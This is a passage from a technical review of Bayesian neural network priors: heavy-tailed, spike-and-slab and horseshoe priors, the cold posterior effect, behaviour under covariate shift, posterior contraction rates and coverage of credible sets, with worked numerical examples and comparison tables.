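The argument for placing priors on functions is that people care about predictions, and the same weight prior can produce very different functions in networks of different widths. A weight prior can also give different densities to weight settings that compute the same function. A prior on functions avoids both problems.

A prior on functions alone cannot guide pruning, because it does not distinguish between two networks that compute the same function, even if one has ten units and the other has a thousand. Weight priors can guide pruning. They also require less computation, because their log density is a simple sum over weights or groups, while matching a Gaussian process requires an extra optimisation before training, with repeated function samples at many inputs.

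Predictive complexity priors are a compromise between priors on functions and priors on weights, since the user judges complexity by the network's predictions but the prior applies to its parameters. A user can do the same with a horseshoe by choosing τ and c based on function samples. This seems the better approach when the aim is a small network, but a direct prior on functions seems better when the user knows how smooth the function should be and does not need to prune the network.

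### Priors modelled on trained weights

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) chose weight priors by examining trained ordinary networks. They trained several image classifiers without a penalty on the weights, so that no prior would shape the result. In a fully connected network, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a filter (a small grid of weights) were also strongly correlated.

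This suggested a Student-t prior for fully connected networks:

p(w) ∝ (1 + w²/(νs²))^(−(ν+1)/2),

where s is the scale and ν the degrees of freedom. Small values of ν give heavy tails, and the prior approaches a Gaussian as ν grows. It allows large weights but has no tall peak at zero. For ν = 3 and s = 1, about 7% of the weights fall within 0.1 of zero, slightly fewer than under a standard Gaussian and less than half as many as under the horseshoe with τ = 1. It therefore limits capacity less by removing weights than by making a few large ones affordable. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) shows that heavier-tailed weight priors also give heavier-tailed priors on functions.

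For convolutional filters, Fortuin and colleagues used a Gaussian prior with covariance exp(−d) between weights d pixels apart. The correlation is 0.37 for adjacent weights and 0.06 for opposite corners of a 3 × 3 filter, so the prior favours smooth filters without making any weights small.

They sampled the posteriors with a stochastic-gradient method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In fully connected networks, the Laplace and Student-t priors gave considerably lower test errors than the Gaussian, with worse calibration on MNIST and better calibration on Fashion-MNIST. In convolutional networks, the Gaussian priors did better in almost every comparison even though the trained weights were also heavy-tailed, so a prior that resembles trained weights does not always give better predictions. On small regression data sets, heavy tails helped little or not at all.

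### The cold posterior effect

In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to the fact that Bayesian neural networks often predict better if one artificially sharpens the posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T), with T < 1.

T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. If one network has twice the density of another at T = 1, it has 1,024 times the density at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the networks with the highest posterior density. Some researchers sharpen only the likelihood, not the prior.

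If the model is right and the computation exact, T = 1 should predict best on average. The cold posterior effect therefore suggests that something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the approximation. The effect matters for sparsity-inducing priors because a Gaussian prior may be one of its causes.

Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors removed the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks, and sometimes reversed it. The improvement at T = 1 was large, which supports the idea that the Gaussian prior caused the effect. Heavy-tailed priors also removed the effect in convolutional networks, but this result is less encouraging because all the priors did about equally well at T = 1. Cooling then improved the Gaussian networks and made the heavy-tailed ones worse. The correlated prior improved accuracy in a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between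 layers, but made the cold posterior effect slightly stronger.

*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) cites these experiments as evidence that the effect tends to vanish under heavy-tailed priors. That is a fair summary for fully connected networks, but in convolutional networks the absence of the effect did not mean better predictions.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors under seven faster approximations, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Accuracy and the effect of cooling depended heavily on the approximation and little on the prior. Cooling had a pronounced effect under factorised variational inference and a weaker one in methods that train several interacting networks.

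One explanation is that a factorised approximation can overestimate the spread of the predictions while underestimating the spread of the weights, as Odgers and colleagues showed in another 2026 paper. Cooling partly corrects the predictions, although the underestimated spread of the weights would lead one to expect warming to help.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues tested convolutional networks and a ResNet, where Fortuin and colleagues had also found no advantage for heavy tails at T = 1. Cheng and colleagues did not test fully connected networks, where Fortuin and colleagues had found an advantage. Neither study tested a horseshoe, which has a global scale and strongly shrinks small weights. The evidence that heavy-tailed priors reduce the cold posterior effect is good for sampled, fully connected networks and weak elsewhere.

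Other explanations do not involve the prior. Training often adds shifted or mirrored copies of each image, and treating these copies as new observations distorts the likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) attributed the effect in their experiments largely to the added copies, and Fortuin and colleagues found that it almost disappeared when they trained their ResNet without them. But Cheng and colleagues cite work by Nabarro and colleagues (2022) in which the effect persisted when the model accounted for the copies properly. Cheng and colleagues also saw the effect without using any copies.

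*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the cold posterior effect can occur only if the ordinary posterior underfits. This fits the behaviour of wide Gaussian networks under factorised inference. The effect also appears outside image tasks. In *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that learned to play simple video games with Bayesian networks scored higher on average at lower temperatures, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures.

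### Inputs unlike the training data

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues also compared priors using very long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Heavy-tailed priors slightly improved results on language tasks, as Fortuin and colleagues report. But the sampled networks performed worse on noisy MNIST images than ordinarily trained networks did.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced this weakness to pixels that are zero in every training image. The weights on these pixels keep their full prior spread. Suppose a hidden unit has 100 such inputs, each with a weight of standard deviation 0.1. If all 100 pixels equal 1 in a new image, they add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the unit's input. Weight decay avoids the problem because it sets unused weights to their most probable value, which is zero.

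Arnstad and colleagues note that Laplace and Student-t priors do not solve this problem. Their spike-and-slab prior left only 5% of such weights nonzero, which would reduce the added noise in this example to 0.22. In their MNIST test, the sparse network's nonzero first-layer weights formed stroke-like patterns, while the dense network's weights looked like noise.

In a convolutional network, the sparse sampler lost its advantage on noisy images and behaved like the dense one. This supports the explanation, because convolutional filters apply the same weights at every position, so no weight belongs only to an unused pixel. A horseshoe with a small global scale should also help in fully connected networks by keeping most unused weights near zero, though it would leave a few large.

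### The priors compared

The wide limits in the table assume one hidden layer and a total output variance that stays under control as the network grows.

| Prior | Zeros | Large weights | Wide limit | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1/H | None | Same proportional shrinkage as small ones | Gaussian process | Low |
| ARD, one scale per input | Exact if one optimises the scales, otherwise approximate | Little shrinkage | Gaussian process for fixed scales | Moderate, because the scales must be fitted too |
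| Laplace or group lasso | Exact at the best fit only | Reduced by a roughly constant amount | Gaussian process | Low for a best fit |
| Student's t | None | Little shrinkage | Gaussian process for ν ≥ 2, stable process below | Low to moderate |
| Spike-and-slab | Exact | Limited by the slab | Mixture if the expected number of active units stays fixed, otherwise Gaussian process | High for sampling, moderate for variational inference |
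| Log-uniform | Approximate, then deleted | Little shrinkage | Undefined, as the prior is improper | Low |
| Variances falling from unit to unit | None, but late units are small | Allowed in early units | Mixture | Moderate, with samplers that tolerate great width |
| Regularised horseshoe | Approximate | Limited by the slab | Mixture if τ falls like 1/H | Moderate for variational inference, high for sampling |
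| Weight prior matched to a Gaussian process | None | Depends on the match | Close to the chosen process at any width | Extra optimisation before training |
| Functional horseshoe on a spline | None | Free within the simple family | Not a network prior | Low |

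## What has been proved about learning with sparse priors?

Statisticians have proved that neural networks with any of several sparse priors learn a function at almost the fastest possible rate as data accumulate. Most of the proofs concern spike-and-slab or other heavy-tailed priors, not the horseshoe, and some priors that are not sparse do equally well.

Suppose we have n observations of an unknown function f₀, with Gaussian noise. The posterior contracts around f₀ at rate εₙ if nearly all its probability ends up on functions within a constant times εₙ of f₀ as n grows. The distance is usually the root-mean-square difference over the inputs. The benchmark rate is

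n^(−s/(2s+d)),

where d is the number of inputs and s is the smoothness of f₀, roughly the number of derivatives it has. Up to a constant, no method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of that smoothness. With 10,000 observations and s = 2, the benchmark is about 0.025 for one input and 0.27 for ten. Halving it takes about six times as many observations with one input and 128 times as many with ten.

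The formula comes from balancing two errors. A good model with k parameters can approximate f₀ to within about k^(−s/d), and estimating k parameters from n observations adds an error of about √(k/n). These errors are equal when k = n^(d/(2s+d)), which is about 6 parameters for one input and 720 for ten. A method is called adaptive if it achieves the benchmark rate without being given s, which is needed to calculate the right k.

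### Structure and intrinsic dimension

A function of ten inputs can be easier to learn than the benchmark suggests if it has a simpler structure. If f₀ is a sum of ten functions of one input each, the benchmark has the same exponent as for a single input, although the constant grows with the number of terms. More generally, if f₀ is built in stages that each depend on only a few variables, the hardest stage to learn determines the rate.

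The function may also be much smoother in some directions than in others. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines the smoothness sⱼ in each direction into s̃ = 1/Σ(1/sⱼ), and the benchmark becomes n^(−s̃/(2s̃+1)). If one of ten inputs has smoothness 2 and the others have smoothness 20, the benchmark at 10,000 observations is 0.044, compared with 0.27 if all ten have smoothness 2. The intrinsic dimension, which is the lowest smoothness divided by s̃, is only 1.9 in the first case.

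Smoothness can also vary from place to place, as in a curve that is flat except for a few jumps. Besov spaces are classes of functions that allow this. *Heavy-tailed and Horseshoe priors for regression and sparse Besov rates* (Agapiou, Castillo and Egels, 2025) describes why Gaussian priors do badly on them. For one such class, with a single input and smoothness s = 1, the best rate is n^(−1/3), but no method whose predictions are linear in the observations can beat n^(−1/4). At 10,000 observations, these rates are 0.046 and 0.1. The mean prediction of a Gaussian process with a fixed covariance is linear in the observations, so the slower rate also limits very wide networks with Gaussian weights.

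### What the prior has to do

A proof of contraction usually starts with one good network and works out how much prior probability lies near it. For example, a ReLU network with one input and six hidden units has 18 weights and biases. If each must lie within 0.001 of its target, and each has a prior density of 0.1 there, the prior probability that all 18 do so is 0.0002¹⁸, or about e⁻¹⁵³.

This is tiny, but the data can outweigh it. With noise of standard deviation 1, a function at distance ε from f₀ typically has a likelihood about e^(nε²/2) times lower than that of f₀. With 10,000 observations, this factor exceeds e¹⁵³ when ε is above 0.18. The prior therefore only needs to give the good network a probability of at least about e^(−nε²).

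For the ordinary posterior, the prior must also put very little probability on networks outside a set of limited complexity, because some complex networks will fit the noise by chance. *Asymptotic Properties for Bayesian Neural Network in Besov Space* (Lee and Lee, 2022) uses a bound on the number of networks that differ by more than ε. The logarithm of this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, so sparsity limits complexity even in a wide network. For depth 3, width 100, weights no larger than 1 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm is at most about 1,600 with 50 nonzero weights and 640,000 with 20,000.

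Many recent proofs avoid this second step by using a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a fixed power below 1. These proofs then require only that the prior put enough probability near a good network. The fractional power weakens the data's influence, whereas the cold posteriors that often predict better in practice strengthen it.

### From spike-and-slab to continuous shrinkage

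*Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning* (Polson and Ročková, 2018) gave the first result of this kind for sparse deep ReLU networks. It proved that, under a spike-and-slab prior, the posterior contracts at the benchmark rate up to a logarithmic factor when the smoothness is known and used to set the number of units and nonzero weights. With suitable priors on the size of the network, the same result holds when the smoothness is unknown.

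Lee and Lee extended the result to Besov spaces and included some continuous shrinkage priors, which make weights small but never exactly zero. However, the settings of those shrinkage priors depend on the unknown smoothness. Lee, Lin and colleagues then covered functions with different smoothness in different directions, as well as functions built up in stages. For the ordinary posterior, they proved the rate

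n^(−s̃/(2s̃+1)) (ln n)^(3/2).

Their theorem assumes a known bound on f₀, a bounded input density and a known range for the noise level. The network's depth L grows like ln n. To adapt to unknown smoothness, they put priors on the width and, for spike-and-slab, on the number of nonzero weights.

For continuous priors, they impose three conditions on each weight:

| Condition | Horseshoe, fixed τ | Horseshoe, τ = n^(−L−1) | Regularised horseshoe, τ = n^(−L−1), fixed c |
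|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of a weight larger than K falls at least exponentially with K | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The density at moderate sizes is at least e^(−C(ln n)²) for some constant C | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Almost all the probability lies within n^(−L) of zero | Fails | Holds | Holds |

The horseshoe's Cauchy-like tail violates the top condition because the probability of a weight larger than K falls only like 1/K. The bottom condition is extremely strict, since n^(−L) is 10⁻¹² with 10,000 observations and a depth of 3. The threshold has to be tiny because small weights can add up and later layers can amplify them. For the network of width 100 above, Lee and Lee's condition allows small weights to be treated as zeros at a resolution of 0.1 only if they are below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

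Lee, Lin and colleagues propose a relaxed spike-and-slab prior, a mixture of two continuous distributions. In a network with T weights, each weight comes from a broad distribution with probability 1/T and otherwise from an extremely narrow one. On average, one weight per network comes from the broad distribution, regardless of the network's size, and about 37% of networks drawn from the prior have no such weights. The broad distribution can be Gaussian, which satisfies the tail condition. Lee, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such an extreme mixture may be undesirable in practice.

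They do not discuss the regularised horseshoe, but its slab also gives it a Gaussian tail. As the table shows, this prior satisfies all three conditions if every weight has its own local scale and τ is small enough. In the example, τ would be 10⁻¹⁶, far below the 10⁻⁵ that Ghosh and colleagues used as the scale of their prior on τ. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about horseshoe networks used in practice.

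### Heavy tails without a sparsity level

A prior can also adapt without exact zeros, a random width or a chosen number of active weights. In *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, Castillo and Egels fix a deliberately oversized network, with a depth slightly above ln n and √n units per layer. Each weight is an independent draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a Cauchy, multiplied by a scale of about e^(−(ln n)²) or slightly smaller.

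With 10,000 observations, the network has more than nine layers of 100 units, and the prior's scale is about 10⁻³⁷. Under a Cauchy prior this narrow, the log density is about 170 lower at a weight of 1 than at zero, while under a Gaussian with the same scale it is more than 10⁷³ lower. The heavy-tailed prior can therefore keep nearly all the weights negligible and still allow the few large ones needed to fit the data.

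Castillo and Egels proved that the fractional posterior achieves nearly the benchmark rate for functions built in stages, for inputs on a low-dimensional surface, and for functions whose smoothness varies with location and direction. The user does not need to know the smoothness or the intrinsic dimension. They limit the network's output to a range known to contain f₀ so that they can measure the error as a root-mean-square distance.

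A version of the result also holds for the ordinary posterior, but it requires an unusual prior on the noise variance. One permitted choice has a mean of about 5,000 at 10,000 observations, even if the true variance is 1. This prior cancels half of the likelihood factor that penalises a large variance. The estimated variance is then about twice the true one, which halves the weight of the data, much as a fractional posterior would.

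The theorem does not cover the horseshoe, because the proof assumes a bounded density and the horseshoe's density is infinite at zero. Agapiou and colleagues removed this assumption in a simpler problem, where the unknown function is a weighted sum of fixed waves and each weight has its own noisy observation. If τ is n⁻⁴ or a more negative power of n, and only the first n weights can be nonzero, the horseshoe posterior contracts at the benchmark rate up to a logarithmic factor. They conjecture that τ = 1/n, the value they used in simulations, also gives this rate.

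### How heavy do the tails need to be?

Tails lighter than a Cauchy's can also be enough. In *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026) studied densities proportional to exp(−|w|^p/p), which are Gaussian for p = 2, Laplace for p = 1 and heavier-tailed for smaller p. They used ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and evenly spaced bends, so the prior was needed only for the changes in slope. The rate they proved improves as p falls. If p falls like 2/ln n and the prior's scale is small enough, a network with about n units adapts to any smoothness up to 2.

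The test used a function with smoothness 1, noise of standard deviation 0.25, and networks of about √n units. The table gives the average root-mean-square error over 100 data sets. Only one of the two versions of the scale uses the true smoothness.

| Tail index p | Smoothness unknown, n = 400 | n = 4,000 | Smoothness known, n = 400 | n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.902 | 0.290 | 0.211 |
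| 1 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.154 | 0.108 |
| 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| 1/4 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.041 |

The choice of scale matters a great deal with light tails, but at 400 observations it hardly matters with p = 1/4. The scales come from the theory and are very small, which puts the Gaussian at a disadvantage. When the smoothness is unknown, the Gaussian's error rises with more data because the scale shrinks as n grows. A better-chosen scale would reduce that error, so the difference in error is not due to the tails alone.

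### A horseshoe that the theory covers

*Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel, 2026) keeps the whole prior fixed as n grows. The networks have one hidden layer of random width, where width H has, for example, probability 2^(−H). Given the width, the weights can be uniform, Gaussian or Student-t. For functions with smoothness up to 1, the fractional posterior achieves the benchmark rate up to a logarithmic factor if the outputs are limited to a range estimated from the data.

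Independent weights with any fixed density q are also allowed if

q(w) ≥ C(1 + |w|)^(−r)

for some C > 0 and r > 1. The paper does not mention the horseshoe, but the lower bound that Carvalho and colleagues proved for its density satisfies this with r = 2. An ordinary horseshoe with τ = 1 and a separate local scale for every weight is therefore covered, with no slab and no tiny global scale.

This result doesn't show that sparsity helps, because the random width already limits capacity. The prior gives width H probability 2^(−H), so only about one network in 1,000 has more than ten units. The weights may still be very large. In the Gaussian version, the output weights have variance H^(3/d), so with one input and ten units their standard deviation is 32, compared with 0.32 under Neal's scaling. In *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, Kong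 and Kim had already proved near-benchmark rates for dense networks with Gaussian weights, using a random width to adapt.

### Horseshoe scales in Gaussian processes

The horseshoe has a clearer role in *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes* (Castillo and Randrianarisoa, 2024), which places it on the input scales of a Gaussian process instead of on a network's weights. Input j is multiplied by a positive random scale Aⱼ before it enters the process. As in automatic relevance determination, a scale close to zero makes the random functions almost constant in that direction. Castillo and Randrianarisoa call this effect freezing of paths.

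Castillo and Randrianarisoa proved that, with a horseshoe prior on the scale of each input, the fractional posterior achieves nearly the benchmark rate even when the smoothness of f₀ and the relevant inputs are unknown. For example, if f₀ has smoothness 2 and depends on only one of many inputs, then with 10,000 observations the proof uses a scale of about 6 for that input and 0.01 or less for the others.

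When the number of inputs, d, is fixed, an exponential prior on the scales also works, so the horseshoe's peak at zero isn't needed. The peak helps when d grows with the number of observations, n. The horseshoe result holds even if d grows like any fixed power of n, but the number of relevant inputs must stay below about √(ln n), which is about 3 when n is 10,000. The global scale must also shrink, and with 100 inputs the recommended value is about 10⁻⁶.

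The deep version feeds the outputs of some Gaussian processes into others and adapts to functions built in stages. The user can choose in advance more layers and more processes per layer than necessary. The theorem still requires a known bound on f₀, and only the number of original inputs may grow with n.

### Variational posteriors

Some of the rates also hold for variational approximations. *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning* (Chérief-Abdellatif, 2019) proved near-benchmark rates for approximations to spike-and-slab posteriors. *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Bai, Song and Cheng, 2020) proved a contraction rate for a method that makes the computation practical by replacing the on-off variables with continuous ones during training.

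Castillo and Egels proved that a factorised approximation to their fractional posterior achieves the same rate as the fractional posterior. The approximation has only two parameters per weight, a location and a scale. The theorem requires the prior to have a finite variance, which excludes the Cauchy and plain horseshoe priors.

This is consistent with the proof by Coker and colleagues that factorised approximations in wide networks are unaffected by the data. Their proof keeps the data fixed as the width grows and uses Gaussian priors, under which thousands of unused weights add noise to the output. Under the heavy-tailed prior, unused weights can stay at the prior and add almost no noise, because they are almost exactly zero. The approximation is penalised only for the weights it uses, and heavy tails keep that penalty moderate.

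All these theorems assume that the optimiser finds the best approximation in the family, or comes close to it. Chérief-Abdellatif left open whether training does so, since the objective has many local optima. The theorems for exact and fractional posteriors likewise do not show that a sampler would reach those posteriors in a reasonable time.

### Constants and practical networks

The logarithmic factors are large at ordinary sample sizes. At 10,000 observations, (ln n)^(3/2) is 28, which raises the one-input benchmark from 0.025 to 0.70. For ten equally smooth inputs, the bound is 7.5, which rules nothing out for functions that stay between −1 and 1, because two such functions can never differ by more than 2. Even with one input and a constant of 1, the bound falls to 0.1 only at about 10 million observations.

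These are upper bounds, and actual errors can be much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues fitted two functions with cusps, using Gaussian weights and noise of standard deviation 1. With 4,096 observations, the root-mean-square error was about 0.08 for smoothness 1/2 and 0.06 for smoothness 1. They limited the width to 64 units in their computations.

The networks in the theorems also differ from those in the horseshoe experiments. Castillo and Egels, like Lee, Lin and colleagues, let the depth grow with the amount of data and give every weight an independent prior. Ghosh and colleagues used one or two hidden layers and a shared scale for each unit, and none of the theorems above establishes a rate for that prior. Lee, Lin and colleagues list convolutional networks and transformers as future work.

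### Are the error bars trustworthy?

A fast contraction rate does not guarantee good error bars. Suppose the posterior puts nearly all its probability within 0.01 of its centre, which is 0.025 from f₀. The posterior is close to the truth, but a region containing 95% of its probability would miss f₀. This can happen in very simple models. According to *Asymptotic frequentist coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016), some Gaussian priors give regions whose chance of containing the true function goes to zero as data accumulate.

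Neural networks pose a further difficulty because different weights can produce the same function. *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (2023) describes how relating distances between weights to distances between functions is an obstacle to proving coverage, but it obtains a coverage result when random error, not approximation error, determines the rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks* (2022) proves coverage for a procedure that sets part of the prior from the data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) builds on Polson and Ročková's rate to study when posteriors become approximately Gaussian, a common way to get reliable intervals.

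For the horseshoe and the other heavy-tailed priors, the evidence comes mostly from simulations. In the wave problem of Agapiou and colleagues, the horseshoe with τ = 1/n was slightly overconfident at all but the lowest noise levels, because it shrank many small nonzero weights almost to zero. Horseshoe and Cauchy priors whose scales fell gradually from one wave to the next gave wider uncertainty regions. Nguyen and colleagues plotted fits with uniform weights for both test functions at 1,024 and 4,096 observations. In all four plots, the 95% interval missed the true value at the bottom of the central notch.
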